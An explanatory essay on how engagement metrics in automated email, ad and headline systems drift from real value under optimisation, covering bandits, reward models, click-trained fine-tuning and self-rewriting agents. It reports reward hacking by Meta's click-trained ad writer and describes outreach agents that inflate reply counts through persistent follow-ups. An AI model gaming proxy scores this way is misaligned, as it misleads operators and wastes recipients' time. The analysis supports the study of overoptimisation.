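# Engagement and response metrics in automated outreach and publishing, and how they drift from real value

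## What the metrics count and what they stand for

Automated outreach and publishing systems are programs that write and send messages to large numbers of people, such as sales emails, app notifications, advertisements, headlines, social media posts and chat replies. Many also adjust what they send according to how people react. Engagement usually means the reactions these systems can log, such as opens, clicks, replies, likes, viewing time and return visits. The operator, the person or organisation that runs the system, rarely wants engagement for its own sake. A software company that sends sales emails wants customers who stay, and a newspaper wants readers who keep paying. The recipients, anyone who receives or sees the messages, mostly want to learn something useful or be left alone.

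Engagement counts are therefore proxy metrics, easily measured quantities that operators use in place of the outcome that matters. The click became the standard proxy because it could be counted directly. According to PPC Land's *Explaining click through rate*, it was the first thing in advertising that could be. Advertisers had to estimate the audience for a television commercial, but a server logged every click on a web banner. Several steps lie between a click and a loyal customer, however, and some information is lost at each one.

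### From a sales email to a renewal

IBM's *Beyond automation*, a vendor's account of "AI sales development representatives", describes software that finds prospects, writes to them, follows up, answers common questions, books a meeting and then hands the prospect over to a human salesperson. Suppose such a system sends one email.

The receiving mail server accepts or refuses an email within seconds or minutes, and the sending service logs an accepted email as delivered. *Consultation publique sur les enjeux économiques des pixels de suivi* (2026), from France's data protection regulator, CNIL, summarises 16 private-sector responses. Because emails in the spam folder also count as delivered, most contributors held that the delivery rate cannot stand in for the open rate. They saw a high delivery rate with a low open rate as a strong sign that mail providers are treating a campaign as spam.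 One contributor disagreed, saying that the open rate measures how relevant the emails are, not whether they reach the inbox.

The system records an open with a tracking pixel. *Tracking pixels in emails* (2026), a note by the law firm BCLP, describes the pixel as an invisible image on a remote server. Displaying the email triggers a request for the image, and the request shows whether, when and from which device someone opened the message. The signal arrives immediately, but it doesn't show whether anyone read the message. Some mail programs, such as Apple's under Mail Privacy Protection, also load the image when nobody has opened the message. Several contributors told CNIL that they can filter out most of these false opens, though they have a commercial interest in keeping the pixel.

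French law also limits which opens a sender can count. *Recommandation relative aux pixels de suivi dans les courriers électroniques* (Darmon and Poilvé, 2026) sets out the regulator's new rules, under which an operator needs consent to use opens to tune its campaigns. A narrower exemption lets senders measure opens so they can stop writing to inactive people, but it does not cover unsolicited business prospecting. A cold sales campaign can therefore count opens only from people who agreed to tracking or, on older lists, did not object.

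A click on a link also registers within seconds. It shows that the recipient did something, but not whether they were interested, tapped by accident, or wanted to know who was writing. Replies take hours or days and carry far more information, but a bare count loses most of it because "please take me off your list" also counts as a reply. A person or software has to sort the replies before the count means much.

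A meeting appears in a calendar days or weeks after the first email, but the entry doesn't show whether the prospect turns up or has any use for the product. A purchase appears in the accounts weeks or months later, but the record doesn't show whether the email caused the sale, because some buyers would have come anyway. Renewal is the closest of these records to lasting value for the operator, and the slowest to appear. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports from a workshop of 26 experts that retention is hard to measure in a typical test when customers decide only at set intervals, such as every 30 days. Renewals also include customers who stay out of inertia.

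Recipients can also respond negatively, by unsubscribing or marking the email as spam. Gmail's spam rate is the share of messages delivered to engaged recipients' inboxes that those recipients then mark as spam. Google calculates it daily and tells senders to keep it below 0.1% and never let it reach 0.3%. Google's *Postmaster Tools dashboards* explains that the rate can fall suddenly to zero after a period of high spam rates, because Gmail now sends the messages straight to the spam folder and few recipients see them in the inbox to report them. An operator that watched only this rate would mistake the drop for a recovery.

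The table gives the formulas, with an invented campaign of 2,000 emails to show typical differences in scale. The formulas for delivery, bounces, opens, clicks, unsubscribes and complaints follow *Rate Definitions*, a documentation page from the email delivery service Mailgun. The page doesn't define a reply rate, so operators have to get one elsewhere.

| Metric | Formula | Invented campaign |
|---|---|---|
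| Delivery rate | emails delivered ÷ emails sent | 1,900 ÷ 2,000 = 95% |
| Bounce rate (email) | emails returned ÷ emails processed | 100 ÷ 2,000 = 5% |
| Open rate, unique | emails opened at least once ÷ emails delivered | 760 ÷ 1,900 = 40% |
| Click-through rate (CTR), unique | emails clicked at least once ÷ emails delivered | 76 ÷ 1,900 = 4% |
| Reply rate | replies ÷ emails delivered | 38 ÷ 1,900 = 2% |
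| Positive reply rate | replies that express interest ÷ emails delivered | 19 ÷ 1,900 = 1% |
| Unsubscribe rate | unsubscribes ÷ emails delivered | 19 ÷ 1,900 = 1% |
| Complaint rate | spam reports ÷ emails delivered | 2 ÷ 1,900 = 0.1% |
| Meeting rate | meetings booked ÷ emails delivered | 10 ÷ 1,900 = 0.5% |
| Sales rate | purchases ÷ emails delivered | 2 ÷ 1,900 = 0.1% |
| Renewal rate | customers who renew ÷ customers due to renew | 1 ÷ 2 = 50% |

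Opens and clicks also have a "total" version that counts every repeat. One person who opens an email nine times can therefore raise the total open rate, and total rates can exceed 100%.

### From a headline to a return visit

The first metric for a generated headline is the impression, which the site logs when it displays the headline, whether or not anyone looks. The second is the click. For headlines and advertisements, clickthrough rate (CTR) is clicks divided by impressions, so 5 clicks on 100 impressions make a CTR of 5%. Google's *Clickthrough rate (CTR)* calls a high CTR a good indication that users find advertisements and listings helpful and relevant. That is a lot to infer from a click, because readers click a headline before they see the article. The click measures how attractive the headline's promise was, but not whether the article kept it.

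Reading time is a crude measure of whether a page was useful to its reader. Under the definitions in Google's *Engagement rate and bounce rate*, a session on a website counts as engaged if it lasts longer than 10 seconds, includes two or more page views, or includes a "key event", an action the site considers important. The engagement rate is the percentage of sessions that meet this test, and the bounce rate is the percentage that don't. (In email, a bounce is a message that the system could not deliver.) The test can count a reader who spends twelve seconds working out that the headline was misleading as engaged, and one who finds the answer in eight seconds and leaves satisfied as a bounce.

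A return visit shows up days or weeks later, if the site can recognise the reader. It seems to be the most useful count for newspapers that depend on subscriptions. Medill Spiegel Research Center's *What causes subscribers to pay for local news* found that frequency of visits was the most important predictor of whether subscribers stayed. Page views and time spent on the site did not predict this accurately. A follow-up article, Medill Local News Initiative's *Are news outlets using the wrong metrics to assess sites’ success?* (2023), quotes the research centre's director, Larry DeGaris, on a stronger result, that higher page views and time spent can be associated with lower retention once the analysis controls for how regularly people visit. These are correlations. People with a firm news habit may both visit often and keep paying, so pushing other subscribers to visit daily might not make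 them stay any longer.

### Whose value

It matters whether a metric stands for value to the operator (revenue, lasting customers and a good reputation) or value to the recipient (useful information, a product that suits their needs and time well spent).

The interests of senders and recipients often align. CNIL notes that both gain when a company uses open rates to stop writing to people who aren't interested. But their interests can conflict over the tracking pixel that records opens. Operators can install it at almost no cost and use it to time and personalise their emails, but it intrudes on recipients, who seldom know that the image is there. Open rates don't measure this intrusion, and companies leave it out of their calculations. The regulator calls it a negative externality, the economist's term for harm that a transaction imposes on someone who has no say in it.

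Third parties can also gain or lose. Nextdoor, a social network for neighbourhoods, emails its users single posts by their neighbours, sending each post 600 times on average. *Let AI Entertain You* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2023) describes how the company's system writes subject lines for these emails and picks the ones most likely to get clicks. For one post, the system chose a generated line about a boyfriend who had left and taken the only car over the author's own opening, "Good morning neighbors". The author had chosen to share the story, but had put a greeting at the top of it. The click count doesn't measure how the author or the boyfriend felt about the new subject line. The paper reports the system's effect on clicks, sessions, weekly active users (people who use the service at least once in a week) and advertising revenue. These all measure engagement or value to the operator.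 To find out whether recipients were glad of the emails, the company would have had to ask them.

### Why operators use early signals

Operators know that clicks don't measure how many customers they gain, but they use them because business outcomes are slow to measure. Large platforms make decisions by A/B test, which randomly assigns users to two versions and compares the results. According to Sigerson and colleagues, platforms with more than 10 million monthly users run 10,000 to 100,000 or more experiments a year, and a typical one lasts between three days and three months. The business outcomes these companies care about show up over quarters or years.

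Slowness is only part of the trouble. *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments* (2023) adds that long-term outcomes respond weakly in the short term and are noisy. Some arithmetic on the invented campaign shows how much this matters. Suppose a new version of the email would raise a rate by a tenth, and the operator wants an 80% chance of detecting that at the usual 5% significance level. A common rule of thumb puts the number of deliveries for each version at

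16 × p × (1 − p) ÷ d²

where p is the existing rate and d is the difference to detect. For a click-through rate of 4%, d is 0.4 percentage points and each version needs about 38,400 deliveries. For a sales rate of 0.1%, the same relative gain takes about 1.6 million. Few companies have that many prospects. Wellbeing is harder still, since no server logs it and surveys cost money and reach only those who answer.

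Metrics that respond quickly are convenient, but they are likely to be worse guides to long-term results. *Pareto optimal proxy metrics* (2023) reports that the more readily a proxy responds in the short term, the less well it detects movements in the long-term goal.

Still, short tests often predict long-run results. Most participants in the workshop that Sigerson and colleagues describe thought it rare for a change to help in a short test and harm in the long run, or the reverse. The participants were largely people who work on the platforms, and they were judging the platforms' business outcomes, not recipients' wellbeing. Facebook found an exception when it cut its notifications down to the relevant ones. Time spent fell at first, so a two-week test would have led Facebook to reject the change, but after a year time spent was higher than in the comparison group.

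### Poor metrics and drifting metrics

Some metrics are poor from the start, and the remedy is to replace them. Time on site was a bad guide to newspaper subscriptions even before anyone optimised a headline for it. Sigerson and colleagues cite an experiment in which Bing deliberately made its search results worse. Users put more effort into refining their queries but gradually came back less. An operator that treated more searching as a sign of satisfaction could have mistaken this damage for success.

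Drift is a change, over time or under optimisation, in how well a proxy metric tracks value. A metric that drifts may have tracked value well at first. One workshop participant gave the example of a company that finds, across its past experiments, that engagement after 7 days correlates with engagement after 60, and then starts sending a notification every 7 days. The 7-day figure rises because people are responding to the notification, whereas it presumably predicted 60-day engagement before because they were coming back on their own.

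This is an instance of Goodhart's law. Goodhart (1984) wrote that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone relies on it for control. His paper, *Problems of Monetary Management*, was about British monetary policy and first appeared in 1975. The better-known wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's 1997 article *‘Improving ratings’*, on the auditing of British universities.

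A company can easily guard against the wrong kind of drift. Nextdoor's system uses a reward model, which predicts from past reactions how well a new text will score. Every day the company compares the model's predictions with new clicks, and it retrains the model if accuracy drops by more than 10%. This keeps the click predictions current as tastes change, but it can't detect whether clicks have stopped correlating with anything Nextdoor or its users value.

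### How much the system decides

A weak metric can mislead an operator more when the operator leaves more decisions to the software. At the lowest level of autonomy, the system only suggests text. It drafts five subject lines, perhaps with a predicted click rate beside each, and a marketer chooses one and sends it. The marketer can reject the top-scoring line if it seems misleading.

Nextdoor's system chooses and sends subject lines without human approval. A language model writes a subject line, the reward model compares it with the opening words of the post, and the system sends whichever scores higher. Because the network has already picked the post for the user, the subject-line system can raise the click count only by changing a few words.

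The sales software that IBM describes also decides which companies to pursue, whom to write to there, when, through which channel and how often. Such a system can raise its reply rate by favouring people who tend to answer, without improving its messages. In IBM's account, the software keeps sending follow-ups, each from a different angle, until the prospect responds or becomes a lower priority. These follow-ups can also raise the reply count, because it includes people who write back only to make the emails stop.

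## How clicks and replies steer an automated writer

Engagement counts can change what an automated writer sends in four main ways. A bandit algorithm sends more traffic to whichever existing text is doing better. A reward model picks the most promising of several new drafts. Fine-tuning trains a language model further so that it writes more like the texts people clicked. An agent, a program that plans and carries out its own steps, can read its campaign statistics and rewrite its instructions without changing the underlying language model. Operators often combine these methods.

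### Shifting traffic between finished texts

An ordinary A/B test splits recipients evenly until it ends, so half of them get the weaker text. A bandit algorithm changes the split as results come in. It has to favour the text that looks best while still trying the others often enough to find out whether one of them is better.

Thompson sampling is a common way to do this. For each text, the algorithm keeps a probability distribution, a curve that shows how plausible each possible click-through rate is. If it starts with no information, the curve is

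Beta(1 + clicks, 1 + deliveries − clicks)

The curve is wide when a text has few deliveries and narrows as they accumulate. Before each email, the algorithm draws one random value from each text's curve and sends the text with the highest value. It will sometimes draw a high value for a text that looks weak but has had little testing, so that text keeps getting chances. *Generate to Explore, Select to Exploit* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Baidu uses the same formula to try out generated headlines.

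Suppose the invented campaign split its 1,900 delivered emails evenly between two subject lines, and A got 34 of the 76 clicks while B got 42. If the operator sends in batches, each line's share of the next batch equals the probability that its true click rate is the higher of the two.

| | Subject line A | Subject line B |
|---|---|---|
| First batch | 34 clicks from 950 | 42 clicks from 950 |
| Curve after the first batch | Beta(35, 917), average 3.7% | Beta(43, 909), average 4.5% |
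| Share of the second batch | 18% | 82% |
| Second batch | 16 clicks from 360 | 59 clicks from 1,640 |
| Curve after both batches | Beta(51, 1261), average 3.9% | Beta(102, 2490), average 3.9% |
| Share of the third batch | 46% | 54% |

A lead of eight clicks is enough to give B most of the second batch. B then does worse than before and A does better, so the third batch is split almost evenly. The algorithm could correct itself only because A was still getting some traffic.

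Past data can supply a better starting point than a flat curve. *LOLA* (2024), a method for content experiments, started Thompson sampling at Beta(1.38, 96.11), which gives every new text an expected click rate of 1.4% before anyone has seen it. (On its data, a rival family of bandits, which favour the text with the highest plausible rate, did better.) The gaming platform Roblox lets a new advertisement borrow from the results of its campaign. Han, Moparthi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploratory Creative Pre-Ranking*, estimate an advertisement's rate as

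(κ × μ + plays) ÷ (κ + impressions)

where μ is the campaign's rate and κ is the number of impressions at which the advertisement's own record counts as much as the campaign's. If μ is 2% and κ is 500, an advertisement with 5 plays from 100 impressions gets an estimate of 2.5%, not 5%. Roblox counts a play when a user enters the advertised game, whether or not they stay.

Meta, Facebook's parent company, has tried Thompson sampling on a much longer list of versions. Lee, Samson and colleagues (2026), in *Offline-to-Online Creative Optimization with Generative Models and Adaptive Testing*, tested 50 versions of a promotional email on 5.1 million recipients in three batches. People wrote ten of the versions and a language model wrote the other 40. The best generated version had an open rate 45.1% higher than the best human one. In simulations based on these open rates, Thompson sampling found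 a winner no more often than sending each version equally often did, but over 100,000 emails it cut the opens lost to weak versions by about 65%. The study doesn't report purchases or other conversions.

### Choosing among new drafts

A bandit algorithm needs hundreds or thousands of deliveries to estimate how well a text performs, but a reward model scores a text before anyone has received it. A system can therefore generate several drafts of every message and send the one with the highest score. This method is called best-of-n, where n is the number of drafts.

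Nextdoor's 2023 subject-line system works this way because ChatGPT's lines did not raise clicks by themselves. In one test, the company compared the opening words of a post, "There is a petition in Papillion to try and get", with ChatGPT's "Support backyard chickens in Papillion, NE!". The generated line was more informative, but its click-through rate was only 56% of the other's. Several further tests found no significant improvement from ChatGPT, even with more detailed instructions. Zeng and colleagues suggest that the chicken line looked like marketing. The clear subject line may also have let people who don't care about chickens skip the email. If so, some of the lost clicks benefited recipients. It isn't possible to tell from the click count which explanation is right.

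The company turned these tests into training data. For each post, one randomly chosen group of users had received the opening words and another ChatGPT's line. ChatGPT's line won if its click-through rate was more than 10% higher than that of the opening words, and lost if it was more than 10% lower. Nextdoor dropped posts with closer results or fewer than 300 sends. That left about 50,000 examples, and ChatGPT's line had won 40% of them.

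Nextdoor then fine-tuned a small version of GPT-3 to answer yes or no to whether a subject line was excellent for a given post. The reward score is the log of the probability that the model answers yes. The question defined an excellent line as "coherent, informative, and engaging", but the yes and no labels came from clicks alone, so the training rewarded being informative only when it brought clicks.

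The finished reward model picked the winner in 67% of pairs, versus 42.5% for an off-the-shelf model. Compared with using the post's opening words as the subject line, sessions fell by 6.5% when ChatGPT wrote subject lines from scratch and by 2.8% when it had to copy a phrase from the post, both without the reward model. Sessions rose by 1% when the reward model chose between that phrase and the opening words.

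Nextdoor also used clicks to choose its instructions, testing several prompts and keeping the one that drew the most. In that prompt, Nextdoor forbade paraphrase, which reduced the risk of false statements. It also told ChatGPT to "make a subject line that brings curiosity" and to cut off the last part of long lines, so that a reader would learn that a dog was barking at something but not what it was barking at.

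Choosing from more drafts raised the predicted score but didn't clearly raise clicks. With two drafts to choose from, the average score was 1.18 times that of a single draft, and with five it was 1.42 times. In a live test, however, picking the best of several drafts did not produce more engagement than the simpler choice between one generated line and the opening words. The researchers thought a technical difference between the test groups might have added noise.

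Meta's email test shows more clearly the risk of trusting the top score. Its ranking model, trained on earlier A/B tests, put one version first out of 50, but that version finished 43rd, below the average human-written one. The winning version had been ranked 19th. The ranking was still useful for choosing which versions to test, because its top 30 included five of the six that beat the best human text. Lee and colleagues therefore use the model to help generate candidates and leave the final choice to a bandit. Best-of-n alone has no such second stage, so a text that the reward model overrates goes straight to recipients.

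Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2024) write in *Large Language Models for Social Networks* that evaluating engagement tasks is not a challenge for Nextdoor because it can use engagement metrics, but this is true only if engagement is the goal.

### Training the writer on clicks

Best-of-n only selects among a language model's drafts, whereas fine-tuning on clicks changes the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output), so all its drafts move towards what the reward model scores highly.

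Meta used click-through rates to train AdLlama, a model that suggests variations on an advertiser's own text. Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, took their data from a feature that lets advertisers test several human-written texts for one advertisement. They collected about 7 million pairs of texts that had run with the same image, title and targeting, so that a difference in click-through rate could be attributed to the wording. Each text had at least 2,000 impressions, and the text with the higher click-through rate in each pair was the winner.

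The reward model learned from these pairs by minimising a loss, a number that measures how wrong its predictions are. For one pair, the loss is

−log σ(r(winner) − r(loser))

where r is the model's score for a text and σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−z) converts the gap between the scores into a probability. If the model scores the winner 0.5 higher, it gives the correct result a 62% chance and the loss is 0.47. If it scores the winner 0.5 lower, the chance is 38% and the loss is 0.97. Training therefore pushes the winners' scores up and the losers' down. Because only the gap matters, the model learns which of two texts draws more clicks, not how many clicks either will get. On pairs it had not seen, it was right about 57% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

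The second stage was reinforcement learning, in which AdLlama wrote texts, the reward model scored them, and an algorithm adjusted AdLlama's weights to make high-scoring texts more likely. The quantity to maximise was

score − β × KL − α × length

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the trained model has moved from its starting model. For each text the trained model writes, theibility of that text under the trained model is divided by its probability under the starting model, and the logs of these ratios are averaged. A text that has become ten times as likely contributes about 2.3. The weight β sets how strongly training penalizes moving away. A high β keeps AdLlama close to the advertising prose it already wrote, where the reward model's scores are more likely to be reliable. Meta added the length penalty because the model tended to write too much.

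Even with the penalties, after a certain amount of training the scores kept rising while the text became irrelevant or repetitive. Jiang and colleagues call this reward hacking, which means raising the measured score in ways that don't serve the intended outcome or that damage it. They dealt with it by choosing which saved version of the model to release, using a small round of human ratings and a second reward model trained on different data.

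Meta tested AdLlama for ten weeks, from February to April 2024, on 34,849 advertisers in the United States. It randomly gave each advertiser either AdLlama or an older model that had learned to imitate well-written advertisements. The main results were:

- The click-through rate of AdLlama's advertisers was 6.7% higher in relative terms, roughly 3.3% instead of 3.1%. The reported standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from just under 1% to about 13%.
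- They created 18.5% more variations, about 19.9 each instead of 16.8. The number of advertisements did not change significantly.

The extra variations make the click result harder to interpret. Meta's delivery system favours the variations that perform best, and it has more to select from when an advertiser supplies more of them. Some of the 6.7% may come from this wider selection rather than from better writing.

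Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that click-through rate is a proxy for purchases, but they don't report purchases or how Facebook users felt about the ads. They still describe the extra clicks as a substantial improvement in advertisers' return on investment, which they would need sales figures to show. They also take the extra ad variations as a sign that advertisers were satisfied. This is plausible, since advertisers had to select each suggestion themselves, but they did so before they knew how much the text would sell.

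Alibaba has deployed a similar system for product titles on its shopping platform. Chen, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *CTR-Driven Ad Text Generation via Online Feedback Preference Optimization*, use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which skips the separate reward model and trains the writer on the pairs directly. Its loss has the same form as Meta's pairwise loss, but the score of a text is now

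β × log(probability under the new model ÷ probability under the starting model)

so the model lowers its loss by making clicked titles more likely, and the alternatives less likely, than they were at the start. Alibaba trained on 500,000 pairs from a two-week live test, each consisting of a generated title and the human-written title it had beaten. Pairs counted for more if the gap in clicks was large and if it reappeared in a parallel group of users. Since late 2024 the system has raised click-through rate by 1.11% and revenue per thousand views by 1.02%, compared with human-written titles. Revenue is closer to the operator's value than clicks are, but the paper doesn't report whether shoppers bought more, or returned more of what they bought.

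### An agent that rewrites its own instructions

The remaining method needs no training. For example, an agent might write sales emails from a page of instructions. Every morning it reads a table of yesterday's subject lines with their deliveries, opens and replies. If questions did better than statements, it adds "open with a question" to its instructions before writing the next batch. The model's weights don't change, so everything the agent has learned is in the text it reads before writing.

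The rewriting step in Meta's email study works much like this, except that the model worked from predicted results instead of live ones. A language model wrote five variations on a human text, and a ranking model put them in order. The language model then described what the higher-ranked texts had in common and used that critique to write five more. An independent scorer, trained on separate experiments, rated the texts 0.36 points above the original drafts after one round of rewriting, 0.22 after two and 0.16 after three. The ranking model still showed a gain of 0.33 after two rounds, because the extra round had adapted the texts to its quirks. Meta used a single round in its live tests.

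*Live-Evo* (Zhang, 2026) describes an agent that stores past experiences and gives each one a weight. Experiences that help with later tasks gain weight and are used more often, while misleading or outdated ones lose it. Over ten weeks of forecasting questions, this improved a standard measure of forecast accuracy by 20.8%. The method suits forecasting because forecasts are checked against what actually happened. An outreach agent with the same kind of memory would instead strengthen whatever lessons had raised its reply count.

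Feedback can also come from sources other than engagement. *CutAgent* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at the Chinese retailer JD.com that makes video advertisements. Clicks train the model that plans each video, but its written memory comes from quality checks for faults such as a missing selling point or mismatched audio. *A/B Agent* (2026) describes an agent that revises strategies for recommendation systems, and its live tests tracked orders and sales value alongside clicks.

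Small samples are especially likely to mislead an agent that draws its own lessons from results. Suppose two email templates are equally good, each with a true reply rate of 2%, and the agent sends 100 emails with each. There is a more than 60% chance that one template will get at least twice as many replies as the other (counting one reply against none). A Thompson sampler would keep testing both templates, because a gap this small is weak evidence. A language model that reads the same results may write down an explanation for the gap and apply it to every later email, unless its instructions require it to check whether the gap could be due to chance.

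### What reaches each loop

All four methods respond only to what the operator feeds back to them, and they differ in when it arrives and what gets lost.

| Method | What it learns from | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Bandit | Live reactions to each text on a list | Texts that nobody put on the list, and outcomes that arrive after the traffic has moved |
| Reward model with best-of-n | Past reactions, turned into a predicted score | Its own errors, until someone compares the scores with new reactions |
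| Fine-tuning | Past reactions, at the time of training | Changes in taste since then, until the next round of training |
| Agent that rewrites its instructions | Any statistics or messages the operator lets it read | Whether a pattern is real, unless it tests the pattern |

The training data in the deployments at Nextdoor, Meta and Alibaba included no purchases, complaints or unsubscribes. Operators can measure these outcomes. *Using item recommendations and LLMs in marketing email titles* (2025) reports that the Japanese marketplace Mercari recorded purchases and unsubscribes as well as opens and clicks when it tested generated email titles. Test results like these help people decide whether to launch a system, but they influence its writing only if they are part of the reward. The self-rewriting agent has an advantage because it can read replies as well as count them, so it could learn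 that many are requests to stop.

Optimisation pressure, meaning how hard a method searches for texts with a high score, rises from bandits to best-of-n to fine-tuning. A bandit can only promote the most-clicked text on a list, and a person can read the whole list beforehand, as Meta's reviewers did. Best-of-n searches again for every message, among drafts that nobody has reviewed. Its effect is still limited, since picking the best of five drafts can make a text at most five times as likely to be sent as it would be with a single draft. Fine-tuning has no fixed limit. Each update can build on the last, until the model regularly uses a phrase it almost never used before. Only the KL penalty and the decision to stop training constrain this change.

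A self-rewriting agent's place in this order depends on how often it revises and what it can change. An agent that revises its subject lines once a month is under little pressure, while one that revises every day and can also change whom it contacts and how often has many more ways to raise its reply count, though its operator can at least read the instructions to see what it has learned. Pressure also adds up when operators combine methods. An AdLlama text that reaches a large audience was written by a model trained on clicks and then promoted by a delivery system that favours the best performers.

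## Why a metric stops tracking value once it is optimised

A click rate can be a fair guide to which of two ordinary emails is more useful but a bad guide to which of a thousand is the most useful. A system that searches for high scores ends up with unusual texts, and among those the link between score and value may be weaker or even reversed. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four forms of the law, which often occur together.

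### Four forms of Goodhart's law

Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. Suppose the true reply rates of a company's subject lines average 2%, with a standard deviation of half a percentage point, and the company tries each line on 400 people. Chance alone then shifts a measured rate by about 0.7 points. A line that scores 4% was probably both good and lucky, and the best estimate of its true rate is

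2% + (4% − 2%) × 0.5² ÷ (0.5² + 0.7²) ≈ 2.7%

The company should still send that line, but it will get only about a third of the improvement it expected. This shortfall occurs with any inexact metric, though an operator can allow for it by discounting extreme results, as Roblox does with new advertisements.

Extremal Goodhart happens when optimisation pushes texts beyond the range in which anyone observed the relationship between the metric and real value. A sales team might find that among emails of 80 to 200 words, the shorter ones get more replies and more meetings. A system that extends this pattern could produce an email that reads only "Quick question?", which gets many replies asking who is writing. Manheim and Garrabrant call this model insufficiency, because the fitted pattern was only an approximation. The true relationship can also change at some boundary, which they call a change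 in regime. More follow-ups may bring more sales until there are enough complaints that Gmail moves the sender's messages to spam, after which they bring almost none. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of open problems in the theory of artificial agents, notes that such sharp changes are harder to anticipate than regressional error, and that using typical outputs avoids them.

Causal Goodhart arises when an operator's own action changes the relationship between the metric and the value. People who are interested in a product tend to open emails about it and to buy it. Putting "Re: your invoice" in the subject line raises opens without making anyone more interested, which Manheim and Garrabrant call metric manipulation. An operator can also intervene between the value and the metric, as when a company raises 7-day engagement by sending a notification every 7 days. Or the operator can act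 on a cause that the metric and the goal share. An advertising campaign that makes every prospect familiar with the brand may raise both replies and purchases, and so be worth the money, but the reply rate will then be a poorer guide to who is likely to buy.

Adversarial Goodhart involves other people with their own goals. If a company pays an agency for each meeting it books, the agency may offer gift cards to get meetings with people who have no use for the product. This is a cobra effect, named after a possibly untrue story that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones. Adversarial Goodhart can also happen without a bounty. Publishers who know that a social network ranks posts by clicks can write for clicks, and the network's ranking then spreads their posts. An automated writer can cause the other three forms without any such motive, because it searches for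 high scores.

### Substance and bait

An invented example shows how a good proxy can turn harmful. Every draft of a headline has some substance V, which is what the reader gains from the article behind it, and some bait B, which is phrasing that attracts clicks whether or not the article is any good. Across drafts, V and B are independent, and each follows a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Then

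click score = V + B

value = V − 0.5B²

Bait harms readers little in small amounts but a lot in large ones. Negative bait, meaning unusually dull phrasing, also harms readers because they may skip something they needed. Across all drafts, the click score is a reasonable proxy for value, with a correlation of 0.58.

Now let the system generate n drafts and use the one with the highest score. V and B contribute equally to the score, so a draft with score s has on average s/2 of each. Its bait varies around s/2 with a variance of 1/2, which makes the average of B² equal to s²/4 + 1/2. Putting both into the formula for value gives

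mean value at score s = s/2 − s²/8 − 1/4

This rises until s reaches 2 and then falls. Only about 8% of drafts score above 2, so an operator who looked at a few dozen ordinary drafts would hardly notice the fall.

The winning draft's score is √2 × M, where M is the highest of n draws from a standard normal distribution. Its value is therefore, on average,

(mean of M) ÷ √2 − (mean of M²) ÷ 4 − 1/4

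With four drafts, the mean of M is 1.03 and the mean of M² is 1.55, which gives 0.73 − 0.39 − 0.25 = 0.09.

| Drafts to choose from | Mean score | Mean substance | Mean cost of bait | Mean value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | −0.50 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.09 |
| 16 | 2.5 | 1.25 | 1.10 | 0.15 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.77 | 1.87 | −0.10 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.29 | 2.91 | −0.62 |

Value peaks at about 0.16 with ten drafts. With 1,000 drafts, readers are worse off than if the system had used its first draft, even though the score and the substance both rose at every step.

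Mean value rises and then falls only because the example assumes that the harm from bait grows with its square, so that each addition does more harm than the last. If the harm were 0.5B, the mean value at score s would be s/4 and more selection would always help, while if it were 1.5B, the mean value would be −s/4 and selection would reduce value from the start. The assumption seems plausible for headlines, where a little mystery does readers no harm and a false promise wastes their time and damages their trust, but the numbers are made up.

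Rare, very large errors can also stop a metric from tracking value, even if the harm from bait doesn't accelerate. A distribution has a heavy tail if extreme values are much more common than on a bell curve. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that if the gap between metric and goal follows a power law with a heavier tail than the goal's, the metric and the goal are negatively correlated among the top scores. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove a related result for fine-tuning. With heavy-tailed errors, a model can reach any reward score while being no more useful than the model it started from, even under a KL penalty for diverging from that model. The reward models they examined seemed to have light-tailed errors. I am less confident that this holds for clicks, since a few posts attract a huge share of them.

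### Overoptimisation curves

Experiments with reward models have found the same rise and fall. Human labels were too expensive for measuring the effect in detail, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, let a large "gold" reward model stand in for human judgement. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and smaller proxy models learned from most of those labels. The researchers then optimised answers against the proxy models and tracked the gold score. It followed these curves:

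best-of-n: d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: d × (α − β × log d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and α and β are constants fitted to the data. Roughly, α sets the early gain and β the later loss. Under best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β). The divergence for best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 0.8 for five drafts and 5.9 for 1,000. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using runs of up to 1,000 drafts, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000 drafts.

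Larger proxy models and more training data reduced the damage. A KL penalty raised the gold score no more than stopping training early would have, though this may depend on the training settings.

If the proxy's errors were just noise, independent of quality and following a bell curve, the gold score would rise more slowly than the proxy score but never fall. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute most of the fall in the gold score to extremal Goodhart. For example, a reward model that has learned to associate length with quality will keep rewarding longer answers after the extra length has stopped helping.

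*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods with no separate reward model. The method Alibaba used for its product titles belongs to this family. The paper used GPT-4's judgements to measure quality.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much optimisation a given amount of data can support. In their theory the best achievable gain grows roughly as

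√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons in the training data and K is the divergence the operator allows. K should therefore grow only with the logarithm of M. When they varied M from 600 to 300,000, the peak gold score followed √log M closely. That makes extra data a weak remedy. Going from 50,000 comparisons, about what Nextdoor had, to Alibaba's 500,000 raises √log M by only 10%.

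Even this is optimistic for systems trained on clicks. In these experiments, the gold model both defined true quality and supplied the labels. At Nextdoor and Meta, the labels were clicks, so more labels would only improve the prediction of clicks. Gao and colleagues call this kind of gap between the labels and what people want the main limitation of their study.

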